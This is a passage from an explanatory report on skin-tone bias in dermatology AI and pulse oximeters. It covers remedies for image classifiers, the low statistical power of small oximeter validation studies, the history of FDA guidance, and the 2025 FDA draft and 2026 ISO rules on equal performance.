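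Neither public image collection, DDI or SCIN, is suited to comparing diagnosis on light and dark skin. DDI covers only biopsied lesions. In SCIN, about 14% of cases are recorded as Fitzpatrick type V or VI, according to Nijjer and colleagues, and these are spread over hundreds of conditions. A suitable study would photograph light- and dark-skinned patients who have the same diseases, using the same kinds of phone, and confirm each diagnosis by biopsy or in-person examination. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* adds that researchers should preferably measure skin tone, state in advance which groups they will compare, and include enough of the rarer cancers. Each group compared would need enough patients to detect a gap in accuracy large enough to matter, and dark-skinned patients with rarer diseases will be the hardest to find.

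That design would show where a program fails, but not what would fix it. To find out, researchers could train several versions of the same program, adding the same number of new images to each. One version would get images of familiar diseases on dark skin, another unfamiliar diseases on light skin, and a third unfamiliar diseases on dark skin. Testing every version on all four groups of patients would show which addition reduced which gap.

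*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* deliberately skewed its dermatology training data by sex, age and skin tone, one at a time, to test which training methods held up as the imbalance grew.

### Remedies

Adding real images of dark skin to the training data has the most direct support. The 2022 DDI study found that fine-tuning, or continuing to train an existing program on new examples, closed the performance gap between light and dark skin when the new examples came from DDI. However, those images all came from Stanford's clinics, so a program fine-tuned on them may still have a gap elsewhere, where the cameras and mix of lesions differ.

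Methods that need no new images did worse. In the 2021 version of the study, Daneshjou and colleagues retrained DeepDerm with three of them. GroupDRO gives extra weight to whichever group of training images has the largest error, and CORAL and CDANN push the program toward features that are similar across groups. The AUC on dark skin was 0.50 with GroupDRO, 0.45 with CORAL and 0.48 with CDANN, compared with 0.50 before retraining. But the training images had no skin type labels, so the researchers grouped them by source collection and whether they showed cancer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well reweighting by actual skin tone would work, though it suggests that developers who never recorded skin tone can't easily correct for it afterward.

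If unfamiliar diseases are the problem, the fix is simpler. Rikhye and colleagues added San Francisco cases of the rarer diseases and retrained only the last layer of the network, which turns its internal numbers into diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 73% to 85% on clinicians' photographs and from 70% to 83% on patients' photographs, about as much as when they retrained the whole network. Adjusting the scores to the expected disease mix, with no new training images, raised accuracy by 4 and 8 points, respectively. Retraining did not change how accuracy varied between demographic groups, so this method improves accuracy for every group without necessarily closing the gaps between them.

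Accuracy also depends on which pretrained network a developer starts from. With just ten labeled SCIN images per category, Kunwor and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 0.41 from DermLIP and 0.19 from the cancer-trained network. A company that wants to extend a melanoma program to rashes might do better to start over from a more broadly trained network.

Synthetic images are an inexpensive way to add examples of dark skin to training data. Shabu and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator on 1,407 ISIC images of dark skin, produced 808 synthetic ones, and trained a classifier on the combined set. The classifier was 92% accurate at sorting lesions by whether they arose from pigment cells, which is not the same as detecting cancer. About 82% of the original images belonged to one of the two classes, so always guessing that class would be right about 82% of the time. The test set also mixed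 real and synthetic images, and synthetic images may be easier to classify when they come from the same generator as those used in training.

The same researchers did report better results on real images when the task was to outline the lesion. But they identified dark skin by computing ITA from the photographs, and Attia and Mukherjee found that this method was measuring shadows and hair. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review, also warns that image generators can underrepresent dark skin or produce pictures that are unreliable for diagnosis. A generator trained on a few images of a rare cancer on dark skin has little information about how that cancer varies.

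Attia and Mukherjee were concerned that a program may use the healthy skin around a lesion as a clue to the diagnosis. They took existing images, left each lesion unchanged, and repainted the surrounding skin in six tones. An ordinary program changed its melanoma diagnosis in 19.8% of cases, compared with 5.4% for a program retrained on repainted images. Because only the surrounding skin was changed, this shows that background color alone can alter a diagnosis.

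On 100 real images of dark skin, the retrained program was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, at 66% versus 64%. A third program, trained on all the available images without balancing cancers and benign lesions, reached 82%. More consistent decisions on repainted images are therefore not evidence of better diagnosis on dark skin.

Chatbot users can include the patient's skin type in their request, but this may not help. Bhagwat and colleagues added the patient's Fitzpatrick type and found no significant improvement. When they gave ChatGPT a type from the opposite end of the scale, it no longer listed the correct diagnosis for 10 cancers it had previously identified, and it identified only 2 that it had missed. Gemini's results did not clearly change. Giving the wrong skin type may therefore do some harm.

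*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that adding a few worked examples to the prompt made OpenFlamingo, a small open model, better at detecting cancer on dark skin but worse at detecting it on light skin. Reporting only the difference between the groups would have hidden that the gap changed partly because results for light-skinned patients got worse.

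## Why validation studies missed the problem

Manufacturers of prescription pulse oximeters usually test new models on volunteers before selling them, and since 2013 most have told the FDA something about the volunteers' skin tone. These tests still failed to detect skin tone bias, partly because a study can include some dark-skinned people but too few to reveal a difference.

Representation means that a group is in the study, ideally in about the same proportion as among the product's users. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists, and it depends mostly on how many people are in the smaller group. In EquiOx, 14% of the 631 intensive care patients had dark skin, according to the American College of Cardiology. That is a smaller share than two people out of ten, but it is about 88 people, enough to detect a half-point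 difference.

### What ten volunteers can show

Suppose a manufacturer tests an oximeter on two people with dark skin and eight others. Oximeters read a little high on some people and a little low on others, even when their skin tone is the same. Say that each person's own mean error varies around the group's average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The 95% uncertainty in the measured gap between groups of n₁ and n₂ people is then

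± 1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With groups of two and eight people, the uncertainty in the measured gap is ±2.3 points. If the device reads 1.5 points higher on dark skin, the study could easily measure a gap anywhere from −0.8 to 3.8 points, and it would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. With 38 people in each group, the uncertainty falls to ±0.7 points, and the study would almost always detect the same gap.

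Even ±2.3 is optimistic, because a real study has to estimate the 1.5-point spread from its own ten volunteers, which widens the range to about ±2.7. Recruiting more light-skinned people hardly helps, since the uncertainty is still ±2.1 with two dark-skinned volunteers and 1,000 light-skinned ones. A study with five volunteers from each group would represent dark-skinned people very well, but its uncertainty would be ±1.9, still too wide to reveal a 1.5-point gap reliably.

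Manufacturers take many readings from each volunteer, which makes these studies look larger than they are. Extra readings give a more precise estimate of each person's mean error but no information about how much people differ from one another. If one person's readings scatter by 2 points around that person's mean error, then with m readings per person the 1.5 in the formula becomes √(1.5² + 2²/m).

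| Dark-skinned volunteers | Others | Readings per person | Total readings | Uncertainty in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 200 | ±2.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 | 2,000 | ±2.3 |
| 38 | 38 | 1 | 76 | ±1.1 |
| 38 | 38 | 20 | 1,520 | ±0.7 |

Single readings from 76 people give a more precise estimate than 2,000 readings from ten people. An analyst who treated the 200 readings in the first row as coming from 200 different people would calculate an uncertainty of ±0.9 and might conclude that the device had no meaningful gap. In a November 2022 briefing for a panel of outside advisers, the FDA warned that repeated readings from the same person leave more uncertainty than the same number of independent readings.

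### Two people or 15%

The rules of the time allowed small studies. Regulators around the world rely on the International Organization for Standardization's standard for pulse oximeters, ISO 80601-2-61. According to *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, the 2017 edition requires observations from only 10 people and has no requirements about skin tone. The FDA's 2022 briefing describes it as not specifying a number of people. Sandy Weininger, an FDA engineer who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, told the FDA panel that it recommends a range of skin colors and requires manufacturers to disclose who took part. By any of these accounts, a manufacturer could comply without testing enough dark-skinned people to measure a gap in accuracy.

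The FDA went further in its guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), which replaced advice from 1992. It recommended at least 10 healthy volunteers and 200 paired readings of SpO2 and SaO2. At least two volunteers, or 15% of the group if that was more, should have dark skin. The agency took the 15% from census figures on race, according to its *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters* (2024). A census share is a reasonable way to set representation, but it doesn't determine how many people a study needs to detect a gap in accuracy between skin tones.

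FDA staff examined 44 cleared applications from 2000 to 2020, half from before the guidance and half from after, and found that the median study had 12 volunteers in both periods. In a study of 12, two dark-skinned volunteers satisfy the 15% rule. Kumudhini Hendrix, an FDA medical officer, told the 2022 panel that such a study "is not powered to determine significant difference between cohorts". So the agency knew that these studies could not compare groups, and it did not require that comparison.

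A stricter percentage would have changed little. The FDA's 2007 draft guidance suggested 30% as an example, according to KFF Health News' *FDA's Promised Guidance on Pulse Oximeters Unlikely To End Decades of Racial Bias*. In a ten-person study, that would have meant three dark-skinned volunteers instead of two, and an uncertainty of ±2.0 instead of ±2.3.

The dark-skinned volunteers might also contribute no readings at the low oxygen levels where the physics predicts the largest errors. Some volunteers cannot tolerate very low oxygen, so readings between 70% and 80% may come from only a few people. Panel member Hugh Cassiere asked Hendrix whether a study could meet the guidance even if its dark-skinned volunteers' oxygen saturation never fell below 88%. She said it could, although FDA reviewers check each application and ask for a justification when they notice such a gap.

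### Who counted as dark-skinned

The 2013 guidance did not define "darkly pigmented", and manufacturers devised their own categories. Of the 22 applications that followed it, ten used three categories, such as light, medium and dark, five used only two, and one used the Fitzpatrick scale. Every manufacturer that classified skin tone did so by eye or description rather than with an instrument.

Leeb and colleagues found that judging skin tone by eye often puts people with medium skin in the dark group, which makes a small study even less sensitive. Suppose one of the two "dark" volunteers in the ten-person example has medium skin and only half the 1.5-point offset. The expected gap shrinks to about 1.1 points, and the chance of detecting it falls from roughly 24% to 16%. Grouping volunteers by race instead of measured pigment has the same effect.

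### One number for everyone

Manufacturers summarized each study mainly with a single A_RMS, calculated from everybody's readings together. With few dark-skinned volunteers, a large error in their readings barely moves it. Suppose an oximeter has a scatter of 2.5 points on everyone, no mean error on light skin and a mean error of 3 points on dark skin. In a study with two dark-skinned people out of ten, the pooled figure is

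A_RMS = √(2.5² + 0.2 × 3²) = 2.8

The pooled A_RMS is under the FDA's 3% limit for finger clips, so the device passes. For the dark-skinned volunteers alone, A_RMS would be 3.9%, which fails. If half of the volunteers had dark skin, the pooled figure would be 3.3%, and the device would fail. Including few dark-skinned volunteers therefore also lowers the pooled error, which can hide the errors that the test should catch.

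The international standard is looser, with a limit of 4%. Weininger said the committee based that figure on the worst-performing devices on the market at the time. In the United States, the FDA's limit applies instead.

Pooling also combined all oxygen levels from 70% to 100%. Hendrix told the panel that the analysis did not separate out levels that matter to doctors, such as 88% or 94%. Manufacturers had no obligation to show how often their devices missed low oxygen, because the FDA had cleared them only to measure oxygen saturation, not to diagnose hypoxemia. Doctors routinely used them to diagnose it anyway.

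### Healthy volunteers with warm hands

All 44 applications in the FDA's sample limited their studies to healthy people. About 43% of the studies excluded smokers, and half excluded people with certain illnesses. The standard lets researchers shield the sensor from stray light and warm volunteers' hands to improve blood flow. They draw blood only after the oxygen level has been stable for at least 30 seconds.

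Validation studies test healthy people under steady conditions for good reasons. Deliberately lowering someone's oxygen is safe only in healthy people, and Weininger explained that steady conditions reduce variability, so that devices can be compared fairly. But these conditions also exclude weak blood flow, which may worsen the effect of melanin. More volunteers would not solve this. A study of 1,000 people with warm hands would precisely measure the gap in accuracy between skin tones for people with warm hands, but the gap might be several times larger for patients in shock.

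Philip Bickler, who runs an oximeter-testing laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, told KFF Health News that his team did not warm patients' hands in its hospital research, although manufacturers usually do in their tests. EquiOx found that oximeters were less accurate in critically ill patients than in healthy adults, according to MIMS's *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance*.

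Hospital studies can also exaggerate the difference between groups. Gene Pennello, an FDA statistician, presented the panel with results from a laboratory study in which occult hypoxemia almost never occurred in Black or White volunteers. Hospitals cannot control SaO2 as the researchers did in that study, so hospital figures also reflect how common hypoxemia is in each group.

Pennello's example was a study of newborns in intensive care. Among infants with reassuring oximeter readings, 11.8% of Black infants and 10.2% of White infants had occult hypoxemia. The rate was slightly higher for Black infants because they had hypoxemia more often, even though the oximeter detected a slightly larger share of their hypoxemia (39.7% against 38.2%) and gave them fewer false alarms.

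This is a fair criticism of studies that report only occult hypoxemia, but it cannot explain the whole problem. The English study of home oximeters compared people at the same SaO2 and still found a gap.

### Clearance by comparison

Most oximeters reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device reads too high on dark skin and nobody has measured the error, a new device with the same error can still count as equivalent.

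Some applications needed no new test on people. FDA staff drew 84 applications to find 44 suitable ones, and 32 of the 84 had not required clinical data. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited this figure to the panel as evidence that the standards for clearance are too lax. The exemption covered changes that did not affect how the device measured oxygen, such as adding software that reports breathing rate, which makes it less alarming. But it also meant that a product line could continue for years based on one early study of a dozen people.

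### What outsiders could see

Doctors and patients could not check the results themselves. The FDA publishes a short summary of each clearance. Technology Networks' *Pulse Oximeters Rarely Tested On Diverse Subjects* reports the findings of Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, who searched 767 of these summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color.

| Period | Summaries | Mentioned race, ethnicity or skin color |
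| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–2012, before the guidance | 412 | 17 (4.1%) |
| 2013–2015 | 87 | 12 (13.8%) |
| 2016–2024 | 268 | 67 (25.0%) |

The FDA's own review looks much better, with 21 of 22 applications from after the guidance specifying skin tone categories. But FDA staff read the full confidential applications and left out those that needed no clinical data, while Ferryman and colleagues read the public summaries of all applications. In the FDA's sample, 22 of the 50 applications from after the guidance needed no clinical data. If the same share held for Ferryman's 268 summaries, about 150 would have described devices with a clinical study, and the 67 that mentioned race or skin color would be about 45% of those.

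So manufacturers were probably following the guidance more often than the 25% suggests, but in at least half of cases the public could not tell. Many summaries that did address skin tone gave little useful information, calling volunteers' skin simply "dark" or "light" or giving only their ethnic or racial background.

The devices' instructions were not much more informative. Only 6 of the 22 sets of labeling from after the guidance listed dark skin as something that might affect accuracy, while 17 listed nail polish or artificial nails.

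### Thirty-four oximeters, old rules and new

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) shows how much the choice of rule matters. The researchers tested 34 oximeters on healthy adults, lowering SaO2 to as little as 70%. They tested each device on at least 24 volunteers, at least a quarter of whom had dark skin, and recorded both Monk shade and ITA. They judged each device by the two existing rules and by the new criteria they expected from ISO and the FDA, which also limit how much mean error can differ between skin tones.

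| Criteria | Devices that passed, out of 34 |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 international standard (A_RMS of 4% or less) | 28 |
| 2013 FDA guidance (A_RMS of 3% or less) | 22 |
| Anticipated international standard | 21 |
| Anticipated FDA criteria | 1 |

Eleven of the 34 devices read higher on dark skin than on light skin, relative to the true value. Only six devices failed the 2017 standard, so at least five of these eleven passed it despite this gap. The researchers did not find a gap in the other 23 devices, which suggests that it is not inevitable.

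Only one device passed under the anticipated FDA criteria, but the other 33 are not necessarily biased. When the researchers simulated studies with different groups of volunteers, 18 devices passed with some groups and failed with others. More devices passed when the groups had more than 24 volunteers.

The precision formula helps explain this. Suppose a rule rejects any device whose measured gap is more than 1.5 points, and each study has six dark-skinned volunteers and 18 others. A device with a true gap of 1 point would fail about a quarter of the time by chance, and one with a true gap of 2 points would pass about a quarter of the time. If the manufacturer of the second device could run three such studies and submit the best, the device would have a better than even chance of passing. Testing the gap directly is an improvement over pooled A_RMS, but with 24 people the result still depends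 partly on chance. The researchers conclude that both sets of criteria need refining, including the number of participants. They tested healthy adults, and say it is unknown whether the new rules will improve accuracy for patients.

Small studies can still be useful when combined. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combines nine studies of one device, with over 10,000 readings. The analysis was sensitive enough to find a difference of 0.28 points between dark and light skin when oxygen saturation was between 70% and 80%, and it found no significant difference at higher levels. Manufacturers with several old studies could therefore have looked for a gap without recruiting anyone new, if they had recorded skin tone consistently.

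### Whether AI devices repeat the pattern

The FDA has cleared most medical AI products through the 510(k) process, the same route it uses for oximeters. Researchers who read the public summaries of 691 AI devices authorized up to July 2023 found that 668 had gone through 510(k) clearance. Only 31 summaries, or 4.5%, described the participants' demographic characteristics. This share is close to the 4.1% of oximeter summaries that mentioned race or skin color before the 2013 guidance, although the two reviews counted different things.

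Results by group were also rare. Sixty summaries, or 8.7%, reported performance separately for any group of patients.

| Characteristic used to compare groups | Summaries, out of 691 |
| --- | --- |
| Sex | 49 |
| Age | 37 |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 |
| Skin tone | 1 |

The last row looks worse than it is because about 77% of the devices were for radiology, and skin tone should matter little to software that reads X-rays or brain scans. Skin tone is essential for software that examines photographs of skin, but the review did not count how many of the 691 devices did this. Race can matter in radiology for other reasons, such as which hospitals supplied the images, so 17 out of 691 is still a poor figure.

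As with oximeters, a manufacturer may have run tests that appear in its full application but not in the public summary. Hospitals choosing a product and patients relying on one can see only the public record.

AI studies are larger than oximeter studies, with a median of 300 participants among the 323 summaries that gave a number. They may still lack statistical power, because a false negative rate depends only on people who have the disease. If 15% of 300 participants had dark skin and one in ten of those had the disease, the rate for dark skin would be based on four or five people. More than half of the summaries did not give the number of participants, so readers cannot make this calculation for most devices.

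Clearance by comparison also creates a new problem for AI devices. About a third of those cleared through 510(k) trace their clearance back to a device without AI, whose record contains nothing about the new program's training images.

### Why early warnings changed little

Neither the problem nor the remedy was new. *Validation of a Smart Ring Oximeter in Individuals With Dark Skin Pigment* reports that the first widely used oximeter, a Hewlett-Packard model that worked without detecting the pulse, was accurate in a large number of Black patients. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* notes that reports of trouble with pulse oximeters on darker skin began nearly 40 years ago. Bickler and colleagues asked for warnings on the devices when they published their laboratory comparison in 2005. The FDA issued draft guidance in 2007 and final guidance in 2013, yet Jeff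 Shuren, then head of its device center, told the 2022 panel that the agency had become aware of a signal about oximeter performance in 2020.

The early evidence was probably easy to discount. The 2005 study had 21 volunteers, and its largest errors were at oxygen levels that few patients reach. An extra point or two of mean error sounds harmless, and devices that had it could still meet the A_RMS limit. The 2020 Michigan study reported occult hypoxemia instead of mean error, and it was published during a pandemic, when hospitals were using oximeters to ration beds and treatment. Both made the consequences of the error much easier to understand, although its size had not changed.

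Ordinary use of the devices also gave little warning, because users cannot report an error they do not notice. A doctor who sees a reading of 94% has no reason to suspect it unless a blood sample contradicts it. The FDA received 12,248 reports of problems with oximeters between 2000 and October 2023. Staff read the 681 that mentioned skin or involved a death, and judged that 101 might concern inaccurate readings. Three of these mentioned that the patient was African American, and another three mentioned skin color. Most of the 101 contained too little information to identify the cause.

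The FDA's advice was also voluntary, and a manufacturer could propose another approach. Ferryman told Technology Networks that her findings "underscore the limits of voluntary guidance alone". Her figures support this, though the rise from 4% to 25% suggests that the guidance had some effect.

Manufacturers had little commercial reason to do more than the guidance recommended. A larger study costs more and might reveal a gap that competitors had not looked for in their own products. KFF Health News reported that, because of industry resistance, experts did not expect the FDA's next guidance to recommend tests in real hospital conditions. Lipnick worried that stricter accuracy rules could make oximeters unaffordable for people in poorer countries, since the very best devices cost $6,000 or more. But price is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Bickler's laboratory found that a few $35 oximeters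 outperformed models costing $350.

Roots Community Health, a clinic in Oakland, California, sued companies that make and sell oximeters, demanding that they withdraw the devices or add warnings. Three manufacturers, Zewa Medical Technology, Veridian Healthcare and Gurin Products, responded by adding warnings about their devices' limitations, nearly two decades after Bickler and colleagues had asked for such warnings.

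## What regulators count as equal performance

A study of ten volunteers will usually find no statistically significant difference between dark and light skin, even when the oximeter reads a point or two higher on dark skin. If that result counted as equal performance, manufacturers could pass more easily by testing fewer people. Regulators have begun to ask manufacturers to show instead that any gap is smaller than a stated limit.

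### How a margin works

The margin is the largest difference between groups that a regulator or researcher declares acceptable before the study begins. No study measures the difference exactly, so researchers calculate a confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. An ordinary significance test checks whether that range excludes zero, while an equivalence test checks whether the whole range lies inside the margin. The table applies both tests to four imaginary studies with a margin of 1.5 points.

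| Study | Measured gap | 95% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Gap shown to be under 1.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very small | 0.3 | −2.0 to 2.6 | No | No |
| Very large | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Yes | No |

The very small and very large studies measured the same gap. A reader who looked only at statistical significance would trust the device in the very small study, though almost nothing is known about it, and distrust the device in the very large study, which is clearly good.

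*Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled nine studies of one device and found a gap of 0.28 points. The gap was statistically significant because the analysis included over 10,000 readings, but it is far smaller than any margin a regulator has proposed. The paper also found a gap across the whole range of oxygen levels with a p-value below 0.05, but this gap was no longer significant after the researchers divided the threshold by four, to 0.0125, to correct for multiple comparisons. The correction is standard practice, but it makes a gap harder to find, which favors the manufacturer. In an equivalence test, a stricter threshold works against the manufacturer because it widens the interval that has to fit inside the margin.

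Someone has to choose the margin, because statistics cannot determine how large a gap patients can tolerate. Most of the argument over the new American rules is about that choice and about how many volunteers are needed to prove that a device meets the margin.

### From a warning to a draft

In February 2021, the FDA issued a safety communication warning patients and doctors that oximeters could be inaccurate. It listed skin pigmentation as a factor, along with poor circulation, skin thickness, skin temperature, tobacco use and nail polish. In 2022 the agency funded two hospital studies, one of adults with the University of California, San Francisco, and one of children with Stanford.

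In November 2022 a panel of outside advisers concluded that prescription oximeters performed differently on dark skin and that this put patients at greater risk. The panel wanted a standard way of assessing skin pigmentation and a lower maximum A_RMS. It also thought that other factors, such as weak blood flow, explained some of the difference. The FDA published a discussion paper a year later, and a second panel generally agreed with its approach in February 2024. The FDA issued the draft guidance on January 7, 2025.

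FDA's oximeter guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the work plan of FDA's device center, listed it only among documents "under construction", below both priority lists. The plan for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, moves the final guidance up to the second-tier list, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). FDA will publish documents on that list if resources permit, so the final guidance may come out within the year, but FDA has not promised it. Until then, the 2013 advice remains in place.

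### What the draft asks for

The draft keeps the laboratory study of healthy adults but makes it much larger.

| Element | Recommendation in the January 2025 draft |
| --- | --- |
| People | 150 or more |
| Paired readings of SpO2 and SaO2 | 3,000 or more, averaging 20 to 24 per person |
| Oxygen levels | At least 30% of pairs in each of three SaO2 bands: 70–80%, 80–90% and 90–100% |
| Skin tone groups | At least 25% of people in each of Monk shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, judged at the forehead |
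| Darkest group | At least half with a forehead ITA of −50° or lower |
| Sex | At least 40% men and 40% women in each skin tone group |
| Overall accuracy | A_RMS below 3% |
| Largest gap in mean error between any two Monk groups | Below 3.5 points at SaO2 of 70–85%, and below 1.5 points above 85% |
| Change in mean error over 100° of ITA, measured where the lamp touches the skin | The same two limits |

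A study of 150 people needs 38 (a quarter) in the darkest group, and half of those (19) must have a forehead ITA below −50°. The ITA rule keeps a manufacturer from filling the darkest group with people of medium skin tone whom an observer has misjudged, but it also makes recruitment hard. Only 7% of the San Francisco adults whom Lipnick and colleagues measured had an ITA that low, so a laboratory recruiting from a similar population without selecting for skin tone would have to screen about 270 people to find 19.

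The two tests for a gap deliberately use different measurements. One compares groups of people whom an observer has sorted by eye into Monk shades. The other fits the device's mean error against ITA, which an instrument measures at the sensor site, so it can detect a steady trend within and across the groups. The device must pass both tests, and in each the upper end of the 95% confidence interval must lie below the limit. The same rule applies to overall accuracy, so a device with a measured A_RMS of 2.9% would probably fail.

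Some less conspicuous rules help prevent misleadingly good results. Volunteers who helped fit the device's calibration curve can't take part in its test. Everyone who enrolls stays in the analysis, and the manufacturer has to report incomplete pairs of readings. If a sensor often failed to get a reading on dark skin, dropping those attempts would make it look better than it is. The manufacturer must also report what share of each skin tone group tolerated an SaO2 of 70%, which would show whether the dark-skinned volunteers contributed readings at the lowest oxygen levels.

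The draft does less for patients who differ from the volunteers. Manufacturers report percent modulation, the size of the pulsing signal relative to the steady one, but only for healthy volunteers. For devices sold for use with weak blood flow, FDA suggests checking SpO2 accuracy on a functional tester, a machine that imitates the signal from a finger, yet the same document cites the international standard's view that such testers are not suitable for this purpose. For children under 12, FDA suggests testing the child-sized sensor on adults of varied skin tone and adding blood samples from children where these are available. A manufacturer could therefore claim equal performance for a child-sized sensor based entirely on tests on adults' fingers.

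If a device passes, its maker could state on the packaging that it had evaluated the device and found it to "perform comparably" across a wide variety of skin tones. Makers of prescription devices would also publish the mean error for each Monk group, with confidence intervals. The FDA plans to publish a list of devices that have shown comparable performance.

### The 2026 international standard

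The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), like the FDA in its draft, has a new definition of equal performance. It appears in the third edition of ISO's oximeter standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), which was published in April 2026 and replaces *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). The European standards committee adopted the ISO text the same month.

The new edition requires more participants, a spread of skin tones, a lower maximum A_RMS and fuller disclosure. Manufacturers must also test the accessories they sell with the device, such as sensors. The most important new requirement is to determine "differential bias", which measures how much each person's mean error depends on some factor, here pigmentation.

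Suppose three volunteers have ITAs of 50°, 10° and −50°, and the device's mean error on them is 0.2, 0.8 and 1.7 points. These values lie on a straight line, and its slope, a rise in error of 1.5 points for every 100° that ITA falls, is the differential bias. Data from real volunteers would scatter around the line. Averaging each person's readings before fitting the line means that a volunteer with 200 readings counts as one person.

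The 2025 draft of the standard required at least 24 participants, including six from the three darkest Monk shades and six from the lightest, according to Pologe and colleagues. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues write that the published edition calls for balanced enrollment across the world's range of skin tones, so its final quotas may differ from those in the draft. ISO's final draft uses 3.0 to calculate how often devices would pass at different study sizes, so the new limit on A_RMS is probably 3%, down from 4%.

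That final draft also plotted the differential bias of 34 unnamed oximeters at an SaO2 of 85%, with 90% confidence intervals. These are about a sixth narrower than the 95% intervals the FDA uses. If manufacturers are allowed to judge their results by them, the same data would pass the international test somewhat more easily.

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compared 34 oximeters and found that far more met the expected international criteria than the expected FDA criteria. If the final rules differ as much, a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that a device meets the new international standard even though the FDA would not accept it as performing equally across skin tones.

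### How many volunteers are enough

Manufacturers want the FDA to adopt the international standard. *Stakeholders* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that more than 50 organizations and companies commented on the draft. AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, two industry groups, called the figure of 150 arbitrary. Both warned that commercial laboratories lacked the capacity for such large studies and that shortages could follow, especially of sensors for newborns. The manufacturers' association asked the FDA to withdraw the draft. Medtronic said departing from the international standard would add inconsistency without making devices safer.

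The table estimates roughly whether 24 people are enough by comparing the difference between the lightest and darkest groups with the margin of 1.5 points. As in the earlier examples, it assumes that each person's mean error varies around the group average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It also assumes that each of the two groups is a quarter of the participants and that the manufacturer must fit the whole 95% confidence interval inside the margin.

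| People in study | In each of the two groups | Uncertainty in the gap | Chance of passing, no true gap | True gap of 0.5 | True gap of 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 6 | ±1.7 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 38 | ±0.7 | 98% | 83% | 31% |
| 300 | 75 | ±0.5 | over 99% | 98% | 53% |

Even if a study of 24 people measured a gap of zero, the device would fail, because the interval would run from −1.7 to 1.7 and cross the 1.5-point margin on both sides. If the device varied less from person to person, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the uncertainty would be ±1.1 and a measured gap below 0.4 would pass. A 24-person study can therefore demonstrate a margin of 1.5 points only for devices that vary little from person to person. Leeb and colleagues took their sample size from the official recommendations of the time, and their study was too small to assess the effect of pigment fully.

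The table also shows how an equivalence test changes a manufacturer's incentives. A small study no longer helps a device with a gap pass. A larger study raises the chance of passing for any device whose true gap is inside the margin, so a company confident in its product has a reason to recruit more people.

The industry groups have a better case against a single fixed number. The manufacturers' association said that the FDA had derived 150 from the data of a "borderline performing device". By the same calculation, a device with no gap would need only about 21 people in each of the two groups, and 84 in total, to have an 80% chance of passing, the minimum chance the FDA recommends. A device with a gap of half a point would need about 36 in each group, and 144 in total. A sample of 150 therefore suits a device that is good but not perfect, and is more than an excellent one needs. The draft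 already partly addresses this by letting manufacturers use an adaptive design, in which they adjust the number of volunteers as results come in.

The warning about shortages is harder to judge, because it depends on laboratory capacity that outsiders can't see. Testing 34 oximeters one at a time on 150 people each would take 5,100 volunteer sessions, compared with 816 at 24 people each. But volunteers can wear several devices at once. Each volunteer in the laser study by Pologe and colleagues wore six, and at that rate 850 sessions would be enough, though competing companies would have to share sessions or laboratories would have to schedule their devices together. The FDA would also let a manufacturer test sensors of the same design as a group, but not clips together with adhesive sensors. The larger requirement is a real burden, particularly for small companies, but "six times as many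 volunteers" overstates it.

The manufacturers' association also objected that the FDA's Monk skin tone groups differ from those in the international standard, so companies would have to print two sets of results that few doctors could reconcile. This objection has become more pressing since the international standard came out. The FDA could meet it by adopting the standard's groups while keeping its larger study.

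ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which develop the standard together, advised the FDA against simplistic approaches to oximeter performance, as McCarty (2025) reported in *ISO, IEC advise against simplistic approaches to pulse ox performance*. A larger study or a different margin will not help much if the test leaves out a major source of error, such as weak blood flow.

### Whether 1.5 points is small enough

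*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, from the English EXAKT study of home oximeters, argues instead that regulators may need stricter criteria than the draft's. The draft would accept a variation of 1.5 points across 100° of ITA, which is about as large as the biggest gap the study measured.

They had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of 1.5 points between ITAs of 28° and −30°, a span of 58°, which is equivalent to about 2.6 points over 100°. The gaps that worry them now are smaller, which shows how much the view of a tolerable gap has changed.

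The margin is stricter in practice than it looks, though. The typical dark and light skin in EXAKT were 90° apart, so if errors rose linearly, a 1.5-point gap between them would be about 1.7 points over 100°, which is outside the limit. Because the entire confidence interval has to lie below 1.5, a device with a true gap of exactly 1.5 points would pass only about one time in 40. In a 150-person study like the one in the table, a device with a true gap of about 0.8 points would pass half the time.

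A gap of 0.8 points still matters. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with an SaO2 of 91%, an oximeter with no mean error missed about 115, while one that read 0.8 points high on average would miss about 189. A manufacturer could therefore sell a device as performing comparably across skin tones even though it missed about 65% more cases in one group than in the other.

If a regulator allowed the darker-skinned group at most a quarter more missed cases than the lighter-skinned group, or about 144 per 1,000, the mean error could differ between the groups by only about 0.34 points. To have an 80% chance of proving that for a device with no gap, a manufacturer would need about 400 people in each of the lightest and darkest groups. Companies that object to 150 volunteers in total would hardly accept 800 in two groups. A tighter margin requires more volunteers, so addressing the complaint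 that the margin is too loose worsens the complaint that the study is too large.

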